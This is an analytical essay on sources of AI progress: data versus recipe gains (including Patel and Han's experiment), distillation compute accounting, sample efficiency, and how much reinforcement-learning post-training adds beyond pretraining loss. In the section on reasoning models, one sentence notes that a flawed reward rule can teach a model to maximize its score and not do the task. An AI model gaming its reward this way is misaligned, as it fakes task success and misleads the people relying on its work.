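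QK norm is harder to classify. If a large training run fails without it, adding compute does not help, so the efficiency gain has no finite value. By the strict definition this is a qualitative gain, unless developers could have kept the run stable in another way, such as a lower learning rate or more precise arithmetic, without making training too expensive. But QK norm lets developers continue along an existing scaling curve, and any ability the larger model gains comes from the extra compute that QK norm made it possible to use.

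## How much of the gain comes from better data

Gundlach and colleagues measured changes to the model recipe but took their figure for better datasets, a factor of 3, from earlier work. Fogelson, a co-author, has since stressed that they do not claim better data must account for the rest of Ho and colleagues' estimate. They measured progress by loss, so their method would miss most of the benefit of better data if it mainly improves performance on useful tasks.

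In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data explains much of what forecasters had called algorithmic progress over the previous three years. The only other advances he lists from that period are new forms of reinforcement learning and late-stage training, which themselves depend on good data, and minor recipe changes such as QK norm and the Muon optimiser.

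Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. It has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2's consisted mostly of random web pages. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those. Millidge also cites the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which prepare training data. Each earned around $1 billion a year, which he believes came mostly from large AI laboratories.

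The Qwen3 example mixes better data with more data. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, and Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion. At equal model size, Qwen3's training therefore takes 18 times as much compute. The spending figures show that laboratories want better data, but not how much compute it saves them. Millidge admits that his evidence is thin and proposes testing the effect directly by training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on 2022 data and on 2025 data, with the same compute each time.

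### Patel and Han's experiment

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran a larger version of this test, which the Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections run from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger, draws on the whole web and uses more sophisticated filters.

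They trained combinations of these at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, with the same tokeniser and context length throughout. At each budget they tried several model sizes and used the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from its own corpus. They tuned the learning rate, but not every other setting.

Loss can't be used to rank models trained on different corpora, because any test text resembles some corpora more than others. Patel and Han therefore compared the models by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, and calculated the efficiency gains at equal scores.

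| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Efficiency gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

The first two six-year gains apply at 10^19 FLOP. Better data saved 3.24 times as much compute as better recipes.

### Changing both at once

Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. They then modeled each score as an average plus one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus, which explained 88% of the variance in scores. The remaining 12% comes from noise and from recipes that work better with some corpora than with others. Most of the benefit of a new corpus therefore doesn't depend on the recipe.

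Changing both the recipe and the corpus reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 15, with a range of 11 to 20 within one standard deviation. Multiplying the separate gains, 12.0 and 3.7, would give 44. The gains would multiply if scores rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope for every combination, because adding to the score would then multiply the efficiency gain. Curves that bend or have different slopes could explain the difference, as could a poor fit between the newest recipe and the newest corpus.

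This makes the split between data and recipe less certain than it looks from the two separate figures. Suppose Patel and Han measured each gain with the other component still at its 2019 version. Changing the corpus first then gives a factor of 12 from data, and the new recipe multiplies that by only 15/12, or 1.25. Changing the recipe first gives a factor of 3.7 from the recipe and then about 4 from data. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 92% of the total gain in the first order but only 52% in the second. Averaging the two orders, as Ho and colleagues did with Shapley values, attributes 72% of the gain to data, a factor of about 7, and the rest to the recipe, a factor of about 2.

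The combined rate of 1.57-fold a year is about half Ho and colleagues' central estimate but very close to Gundlach's estimate of 1.6-fold for models of roughly this size.

### What counts as better data

The Pile, one of the newer corpora, did much worse than OpenWebText. It was meant to be more varied, and combines 22 sources including medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates. OLMES mostly tests knowledge of the kind found in ordinary English web pages, so much of that variety probably didn't help. The Pile might well have beaten OpenWebText on a coding benchmark. Patel and Han expect that other benchmarks would give very different figures, so the factor of 12 measures how much better the data became for one kind of test.

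The recipes have a similar problem, because a small model with a short context cannot show the full value of changes like QK norm. Patel and Han agree with Millidge that such research has mattered mainly by making larger runs possible. They tested only public recipes and corpora, and did not include synthetic or expert-written data, the kinds Millidge considers most important. Leading laboratories may have made faster progress on both recipes and data.

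Experiments this small also can't show the benefit of having more text. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains, so the gain from data comes from better text and not a larger supply. A frontier developer could hardly use OpenWebText, because a run on 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat it about 1,700 times.

### Does filtering help large models as much?

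Filtering may matter less at larger scales, because a large model has the capacity to learn from low-quality text as well as good text. A small model can learn only a little, so its developer has to choose the text carefully.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this with about 670 million random tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They compared this unfiltered text with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of it. For a model with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to beat four of the five. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five after enough training, with many passes over the same text. Adding web pages with their words shuffled even improved a model with 330 million parameters, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

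Filtering stops helping above a certain amount of compute, and this threshold is higher for larger collections. Mohri and colleagues predict a threshold of about 10^30 FLOP for a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens. That is 2,000 times their figure of 5 × 10^26 for the largest current runs, so filtering should still help those runs. The prediction is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample had only 10 billion tokens.

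Strict filtering also leaves less text, which developers must repeat. According to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), about four passes over a dataset work as well as the same amount of new text, but further passes help less and less. A small experiment may use a carefully filtered corpus only once, while a large run repeats it many times, so an advantage measured in the small experiment may disappear in the large run. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that models trained on unfiltered text without repetition did better than models trained on repeated, strictly filtered text, though moderate filtering with some repetition was probably better than either. Repetition hurt mixture-of-experts models, which many frontier developers use, more than dense ones.

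*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. German models with 350 million parameters did better when trained on repeated high-quality text than on a random selection, and the advantage survived fine-tuning. But the models went through at least one of the filtered sets only about three times, few enough that repetition does little harm. These results suggest that Patel and Han's 12-fold gain would shrink in larger models if it came only from filtering. The greater supply of text would tend to counteract this, but nobody has measured the combined effect at frontier scale.

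### The teacher's compute

In distillation, a smaller model (the student) is trained on the predictions of a larger one (the teacher). This can make the gain from data look larger than it is, because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Ordinary training text gives only the word that came next, while the teacher gives a probability for every word that could have. For the gap at the end of "this is the beginning of a beautiful", for example, Google's BERT gave high probabilities to "day" and "life" and lower ones to many other plausible words. A student can learn more from these probabilities than from a single correct answer.

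In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019), Sanh, Debut and colleagues trained a student model with 40% fewer parameters than BERT that kept 97% of BERT's score on a set of language tests. Epoch AI says that training the student took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, which looks like a 33-fold efficiency gain.

That figure may refer to RoBERTa, a more heavily trained successor to BERT. Sanh and colleagues used 8 chips for about 90 hours, or about 720 chip-hours. They compare this with RoBERTa's training, which took a day on 1,024 similar chips, or 24,576 chip-hours. This ratio is also 3%, so the saving compared with BERT may be smaller.

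The 3% figure still shows how the accounting works. Suppose training the teacher takes 100 units of compute and training the student takes 3. If the developer trains the teacher only to make this one student, the total is 103 units and there is no saving. If ten students share the teacher, each takes 13 units, a 7.7-fold gain. With a hundred students, each takes 4 units, a 25-fold gain. The gain reaches 33-fold only if the teacher's compute is not counted.

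Sanh and colleagues also started DistilBERT with parameters copied from every second layer of BERT, its teacher. When they started from random parameters instead, the average test score fell by 3.7 points, more than the 2.5-point gap between DistilBERT and BERT.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Distillation Scaling Laws* by fitting a formula to many student and teacher models. Distillation beats ordinary training up to a compute budget that grows with the size of the student, provided the teacher already exists or will serve many students. Ordinary training is better if a developer wants only one student and would first have to train a teacher.

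Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the question. It makes sense to leave it out when estimating how much compute a rival needs to copy an existing ability, because the rival doesn't have to supply it. But it belongs in the total when estimating how much better laboratories have become at creating that ability in the first place. The same applies when a larger model writes the training text, as with much synthetic data.

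Recent savings are usually smaller than 33-fold when researchers measure them on more than one test. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the output of its reasoning model R1. This distillation cut the pretraining compute needed by orders of magnitude on one mathematics benchmark, but only several-fold on a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can save several-fold across a broad range of abilities. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), leading developers now also use distillation widely in post-training, so the accounting problem affects frontier models as well as small ones.

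### Learning from less data

Better data can improve a model without improving sample efficiency, which is how much a model learns from a given amount of data. Patel argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that this is mostly what has happened. He sees little clear progress in sample efficiency.

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls this a nearly million-fold difference, which is right for a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, but the factor is 50,000 for one trained on 10 trillion.

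His later experiment with Han gives this view some support. Their recipe gain of 3.7 is a saving in compute. Developers divide compute roughly equally between model size and data, so the gain corresponds to needing about half as many tokens for the same score. That is a modest improvement for six years of public research, at least in small models.

Patel also points out that the best open models trail closed ones by only about four months. He takes this short delay as evidence that data drives progress, because competitors can collect a model's answers through its public interface but cannot copy its training methods that way. The evidence is suggestive at best, since methods can also spread quickly. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

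One possible explanation for the gap between people and models is that the human brain is much larger than any current model, and larger models need less data. Patel answers with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss. If a developer divides compute optimally between model size and data, the formula's parameter term is 0.82 (0.28/0.34) times its data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large at the same loss. The model would then need about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)), which Patel rounds to 10.

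This calculation understates how much size could save for actual frontier models. Developers train them on up to 100 times more tokens than is optimal for their size, because smaller models are cheaper to run. If we start from such a model, the same formula gives a saving of about 140-fold. That is still far below 50,000, so Patel's conclusion holds even though his figure is too low.

Evolution might also have given people a head start. Patel replies that the human genome is far too small to store the terabytes of parameters in a frontier model. But it could still supply useful starting assumptions, and people learn many more in childhood. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites an experiment in which researchers disguised the objects in a simple video game, so that players could no longer recognise things like ladders. People then took more than 20 minutes to finish, up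 from under 2. Much of people's apparent speed at learning new tasks therefore comes from what they already know, so comparing them with an untrained network is unfair.

Children also see, hear and touch the world. The same essay estimates that by the age of 12, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a frontier text corpus contains. Patel puts all sensory input at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, thousands of times less than the essay's estimate. The gap shows how uncertain such conversions are. Patel's better argument is that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as everyone else, so the sensory data they lack cannot be essential.

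Some readers of the Dwarkesh Podcast questioned the comparison. Language models predict the next word better than people do, so a formula for prediction loss may not be a fair measure of how efficiently either learns. A trained model can also pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its prompt, which is a strong point against the claim that models always learn slowly. Patel would presumably reply that teaching a model a lasting skill still takes far more examples than a person needs, with hundreds of experts writing tasks and sample answers for a single kind of office work.

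Developers have also had little reason to use data efficiently while unused text was plentiful. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a method for training a model to write new documents related to those in its corpus. Training on these documents recovered up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times more original text would have brought, without using a larger model as a teacher. The method takes extra compute, so it would appeal mainly to developers who are short of text.

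### Has the learning method changed in kind?

The evidence on pretraining suggests that the learning method has improved gradually. In Patel and Han's experiment, training with the 2019 recipe and corpus took about 15 times as much compute to match the 2025 versions. At the scale of the experiment, that much extra compute is easy to obtain, so the gain is quantitative.

Better data can give a model a new kind of ability without any change in the learning method. For example, a model trained only on OpenWebText would never learn a programming language that appears nowhere in it, however long it trained, but adding a few suitable documents might be enough. A new ability is therefore weak evidence of a new learning method unless the training data stayed the same.

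Much more sample-efficient methods exist in narrow settings. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives the example of EfficientZero V2, which learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan ahead. After the equivalent of two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human benchmark on 15 of them. It did badly on several games that require long exploration with few rewards. Nobody has shown that the approach works for language models across the range of tasks they now handle.

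## What post-training adds that pretraining loss does not show

Developers have greatly improved language models by applying reinforcement learning after pretraining, in a simpler form than EfficientZero's. Studies that measure progress by pretraining loss capture none of this gain.

### How reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model

OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Training such models relies on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or coding tasks with tests. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the checking program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the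 average reward. Nobody has to write sample solutions or grade the reasoning.

In a single step, the model might make eight attempts at a problem and get two right, so the average reward is 0.25. GRPO, a common algorithm, makes the tokens of the two right attempts more likely, because their reward is 0.75 above the average, and the tokens of the six wrong ones slightly less likely. The model then makes new attempts with its adjusted parameters. If all eight attempts fail, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

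The reward depends only on the final answer, so training strengthens any habit that leads to more right answers, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working. These habits make answers longer, but they are worth the extra length because errors accumulate. If each step of a 100-step solution is 99% reliable, the whole solution is right only 37% of the time. Catching and fixing nine out of ten errors raises that to 90%.

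The reward is only as reliable as the check that produces it. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic runs thousands of these training environments, and a flaw in the reward rules of even one can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task.

Pretraining loss cannot capture any of this. Developers measure it on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins, so a loss figure for o1 is the loss of its base model. Measuring the finished model would not help much, because the test measures how well the model predicts the next token of someone else's text, without any reasoning beforehand. OpenAI lists this among the weaknesses of its own metric. Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain-of-thought reasoning, does not lower a model's perplexity, although it makes the model far more capable.

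### Equal loss, unequal ability

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to OpenAI's disclosure by publishing Anthropic's losses too, and compared both companies' losses with capability scores. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The table gives the figures as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
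|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The Claude losses cannot be compared with OpenAI's. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration, so it is safer to compare scores within each company than between the two.

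Among OpenAI's models, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. On Epoch AI's fitted curve for the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, a rise from 127 to 149 would raise a model's expected score from 2% to 68%. The gap does not depend on using Anthropic's version of the index. Epoch AI publishes scores of 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3, with 90% intervals about three points wide. On Epoch AI's index, the best reasoning models gained 13 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5, while models without reasoning training gained about 6 points a year.

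GPT-4o and o1 are the most informative pair, because OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o. If so, they share their pretraining, and the 15.5-point difference comes from later training and o1's longer answers. Their equal loss rules out the simplest alternative, that o1 started from a base model with much lower loss, but it doesn't prove that they share a base model, since two different models can have the same loss by coincidence.

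GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, so a limit on loss alone would block GPT-4.5 but allow o3, the more capable model. This is Kaplan's main objection to using loss as a speed limit. But GPT-4.5 also scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so lower loss still seems to help. If score kept rising linearly as loss fell, at the rate between those two models, a model with GPT-4o's kind of post-training would reach o3's score at a loss of about 0.84. OpenAI has since reached 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so pretraining alone might eventually have reached o3's score. However, two models are weak evidence for a linear trend, and GPT-4.5's post-training probably differed from GPT-4o's. A better test would be to give a 2026 base model the post-training that GPT-4o received, but no developer has a commercial reason to do that.

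thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's losses as evidence that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. This goes a little too far. A constant loss can hide progress in pretraining if the developer uses better methods to make models cheaper instead of stronger. The same post also mentions a concern that OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons across that change. It would not affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3.

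Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan as writing that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but not an upper one. Post-training can add an unknown amount of ability to a given base model. Kaplan also points out that developers can make loss worse without making the finished model worse, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or by adding a second training objective. Loss is therefore only loosely related to ability even before reinforcement learning begins.

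### Expressing the gain as compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gains of post-training techniques that came before reasoning models. They compared results from published papers and ran no experiments of their own.

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It did better than GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much compute to train. The gain from fine-tuning was therefore equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in training compute, and the fine-tuning itself used about 0.1% of the original training compute. On another set of questions, Toolformer beat a larger model that had used only 7 times as much compute, so the lower bound there is 7-fold. These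 bounds depend partly on which larger models were available for comparison.

| Technique | Equivalent increase in training compute | Increase in compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use (Toolformer) | over 20-fold | none |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9-fold | 10-fold |
| A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26-fold in mathematics | 200-fold |
| Training on human preferences (InstructGPT) | over 3,900-fold at following instructions | none |

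According to Epoch AI's summary of the survey, a single technique usually brings an estimated gain of 5 to 30 times. The gain from InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, is far outside that range, but no single figure describes it well, because it was more than 130-fold on some other language tests and zero on many. Davidson and colleagues left open how much the techniques bring in combination. When Gundlach and colleagues combined changes to the model recipe, the gains did not multiply.

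Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Ho and Berg (2025), gives the main estimate for reasoning models. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against pretraining compute, used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1, and divided this by the compute used for GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the ratio was about 9. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from.

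The estimate depends on correctly matching each reasoning model to the model it was built from, which the companies had not disclosed. Ho and Berg assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (informally called Claude 3.6) with added reasoning training. Kaplan's figures now give that assumption some support, since both models have a loss of 0.279. Ho and Berg were least sure about o3, which they suspected OpenAI might have built on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and o3's slightly lower loss does not settle the question.

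They suggest that reasoning plausibly brought a larger gain than the Transformer, at least on these benchmarks. Whether that is right depends on scale, because a factor of 10 is more than the 6.3 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the Transformer at 10^15 FLOP, but far less than the factor of thousands their curves imply at 10^23 FLOP.

The benefit was also uneven. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, but it raised scores on most of the others by more than five percentage points. Scores improved most in mathematics. They hardly improved in guessing where a photograph was taken or in creative writing, which a program cannot easily check. Benchmarks mostly consist of questions with clear answers, so they probably overstate how much reasoning helps with everyday work.

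### Where the conversion breaks down

Comparisons of training compute leave out the extra compute a reasoning model needs each time someone uses it. According to Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplies that by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many. Ho and Berg estimate that the training and the extra thinking contributed about equally to the gain, but the gain tends to grow with the token budget, so no single number describes the model.

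A larger model also takes more compute to use, but the increase is much smaller than with reasoning. If a developer splits ten times the training compute evenly between size and data, the model becomes 3.2 times as large and each token takes 3.2 times as much compute to generate. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations to generate a token and about 6N to train on one. Suppose that reasoning makes answers 30 times as long and adds 20% to training compute. The reasoning model then uses less compute overall than the larger model until users have requested answers that, without reasoning, would total roughly as many tokens as the base model read in training. After that, the larger model uses less. For a popular product, much of the compute that reasoning appears to save is therefore moved from training to use.

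Because the curve is S-shaped, an error of a few points near the top of a benchmark can greatly change the estimated gain. If ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.8, going from 50% to 54% takes 1.6 times as much compute, but going from 95% to 99% takes more than 100 times as much. As in the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, other improvements in the older models probably make the estimated gain too small.

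Outsiders also cannot turn these one-off estimates into a yearly rate because, according to Epoch AI, developers publish too little about post-training compute. Epoch's main example of a direct estimate is threefold a year, from Anthropic, which calls the figure informal and does not explain it. Ho's best guess for progress across all stages of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold, though he says his guess might change from day to day.

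The larger difficulty is that the equivalent training run may be impossible. Epoch AI notes that there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than the one for xAI's Grok 4, and that synthetic text would probably change how performance scales. A tenfold gain over GPT-4o is still quantitative, because developers could feasibly have used ten times the compute. But an estimated gain of several thousandfold may refer to a run that nobody could carry out.

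For some tasks, there may be no equivalent increase in scale. A Transformer uses a fixed number of layers to process each token, and larger models have relatively few extra layers. A model of any size would therefore have to write out many intermediate steps to complete a proof with thousands of dependent steps. GPT-4o could also write out its steps, so this alone does not make o1 different in kind. The difference depends on whether a larger GPT-4o would have learned to stay on track over such a long working, and the scores of models that give short answers provide little indication of that.

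### New abilities or better use of old ones

Even if we knew the size of the gain, its source would be open to dispute. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it might only make the model more likely to use methods it learned in pretraining. OpenAI takes the second view, describing reinforcement learning as one of several ways to elicit a base model's latent capabilities. GPT-4 could already make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and OpenAI says this led it to develop reasoning models. Kaplan's comparison cannot settle this question, because the base model's loss would be the same in either case.

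Yue and colleagues tested the question by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Yue and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the share solved within 128 attempts was about nine percentage points higher for the 32-billion-parameter base model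 than for the trained model. They found the same pattern in coding and in questions about images.

For example, a base model might solve one problem on 5% of attempts and another on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second, so its average score on one attempt rises from 3.5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model will probably solve both, and its average chance of solving a problem at least once is 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model. Training has made the model much more reliable on a problem it could already sometimes solve, but it has lost a solution it used to find occasionally.

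The base models' advantage in mathematics could have come from lucky guesses, since a model may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 questions on which it was right less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them at least one answer had correct reasoning throughout. The trained model had also solved 25 such questions, 23 of them with at least one correctly reasoned answer. In coding, a program has to pass every test, which makes guessing almost impossible, so the similar result there is good supporting evidence.

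They also found that the base models assigned a reasonable probability to the trained models' reasoning, so the trained models were not using methods that were new to the base models. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. With distillation, however, a student model could learn patterns of reasoning from a stronger teacher and then solve problems that its base model could not.

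The evidence is strong for the models in the study, but the gain still matters. A model that solves a problem 60% of the time on its first attempt is far more useful than a base model that solves it 1% of the time, which needs 91 attempts to have the same chance of solving it once. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the 91, which is easy when a program can check it and often impossible otherwise.

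For long tasks, making good choices more likely can amount to a new ability. If a task requires 20 decisions in a row and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability to 97% per decision, it will succeed 54% of the time, without having learned any decision it could not make before. The ability was latent in the base model, but it was useless in practice because finding it would take about a million attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts even random tokens would eventually contain a correct solution, so they limit their test to a feasible number, such as 128 or 1,024. Their test therefore depends on what is feasible, as does the distinction between quantitative and qualitative gains.

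### Longer training and harder problems

Most of the training runs that Yue and colleagues examined were small by leading labs' standards, and several used fairly easy problems. The researchers limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that more training, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction might change the result.

In *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), a team at Nvidia tested longer training on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. This is a counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning never extends the range of problems a model can solve. But the starting model was small and had already learned from the output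 of a larger reasoning model, so the result may not carry over to a large base model with broad knowledge.

*ProRL* and the earlier study are compatible if the outcome depends on how long training lasts and which problems it uses. Short training on problems that the model sometimes solves mainly makes the solutions it already finds more likely. To go further, the model has to succeed occasionally on problems near the limit of its ability, and then build on those successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which puts the training problems in a suitable order, can take a model beyond its base. A curriculum could plausibly do this by raising the success rate on hard problems. A problem with a success rate of one in a million gives no reward in any practical number of attempts, but training on easier versions may raise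 that rate to one in a hundred, and the model can then learn from the problem directly.

Even after such a result, researchers could disagree about what counts as "new". A solution that combines ten steps in an unfamiliar order is new as a whole, though the base model could already perform each step. Researchers can more productively ask which scores a training method can reach and how much compute it needs, because they can measure both.

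### Learning faster and ending higher

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how performance changes as a model receives more reinforcement learning. They used new problems of the same kind as the training problems, and found that an S-shaped curve fitted the success rate better than the power laws that researchers use for pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, gives the formula as:

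R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the success rate that the model approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Improvements that lower C_mid or raise B make the model learn faster, while those that raise A let it reach a higher success rate. The study behind the formula used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

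The following table compares three imaginary methods that all start at 20% and have B equal to 1. The baseline has a final level of 60% and reaches its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours. The faster method reaches its midpoint at 5,000 GPU-hours. The method with the higher final level, 70%, does not reach its midpoint until 20,000 GPU-hours.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Baseline | Faster learning | Higher final level |
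|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GPU-hours | 40% | 47% | 37% |
| 100,000 GPU-hours | 56% | 58% | 62% |
| 1,000,000 GPU-hours | 60% | 60% | 69% |

A researcher who stopped at 10,000 GPU-hours would choose the method that learns faster and reject the one with the higher final score. In this example, the baseline can always match the faster method with twice the compute. To match the method with the higher final score, it needs 1.5 times as much compute at a score of 55%, 5.5 times at 59% and about 50 times at 59.9%. No amount of compute gets the baseline above 60%.

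This lets researchers test whether a gain is quantitative or qualitative. If a new method changes only the speed of learning, the old method could have produced the same result with more compute, and the gain is quantitative as long as that compute is affordable. If it raises the final level, no amount of reinforcement learning with the old method would reach the new method's highest scores. Researchers can fit curves to shorter runs of both methods and compare the two values of A, which avoids running the old method at enormous cost.

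The result applies only to one starting model and one set of training problems. A higher A does not mean the older method would fail with a better base model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, model scale mattered most among the factors in the study. A large mixture-of-experts model used one sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to match and then surpass a dense model with 8 billion parameters. A gain that looks qualitative because more reinforcement learning alone cannot produce it may therefore be quantitative if more pretraining can.

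A is also hard to estimate unless the run is long enough for the curve to flatten. Around the midpoint, the curve is nearly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and its slope depends on B multiplied by A − R₀. A steeper curve with a lower final level can therefore look almost the same as a gentler curve with a higher one. For example, a curve with A = 60% and B = 1 can stay within one percentage point of a curve with A = 70% and B = 0.8 over a tenfold range of compute.

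*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found this problem in practice. The flat part of the S-shaped curve usually lies far beyond the compute available for most training runs. A simpler formula, in which performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, fitted the observed part just as well, and both explained more than 99% of the variation on average. In mathematics, their predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. The straight line has no upper limit, so it cannot hold indefinitely for success rates, which stop at 100%. But as long as it fits the data as well as the S-shaped curve does, an estimate of A depends mostly on the chosen formula.

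Researchers could strengthen the test by combining it with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, a trained model's final success rate on one attempt should not exceed its base model's pass@k on the same problems, with k large but still practical. If the trained model clearly exceeded it on problems where guessing doesn't work, it would have gained something that neither more attempts nor better selection could have produced from the base model.

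## Whether new abilities appear at thresholds

New abilities often seem to arrive suddenly, even though pretraining loss falls smoothly as compute grows. Much of this apparent suddenness comes from errors accumulating over long tasks. If a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 12% of the time. Raising its accuracy per step to 99% raises its success rate on the whole task to about 82%.

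If ℓ is the loss on each step, the chance of n right steps in a row is:

success = e^(−nℓ)

A small fall in loss matters more on longer tasks. The table assumes that ten times the compute halves the error rate per step.

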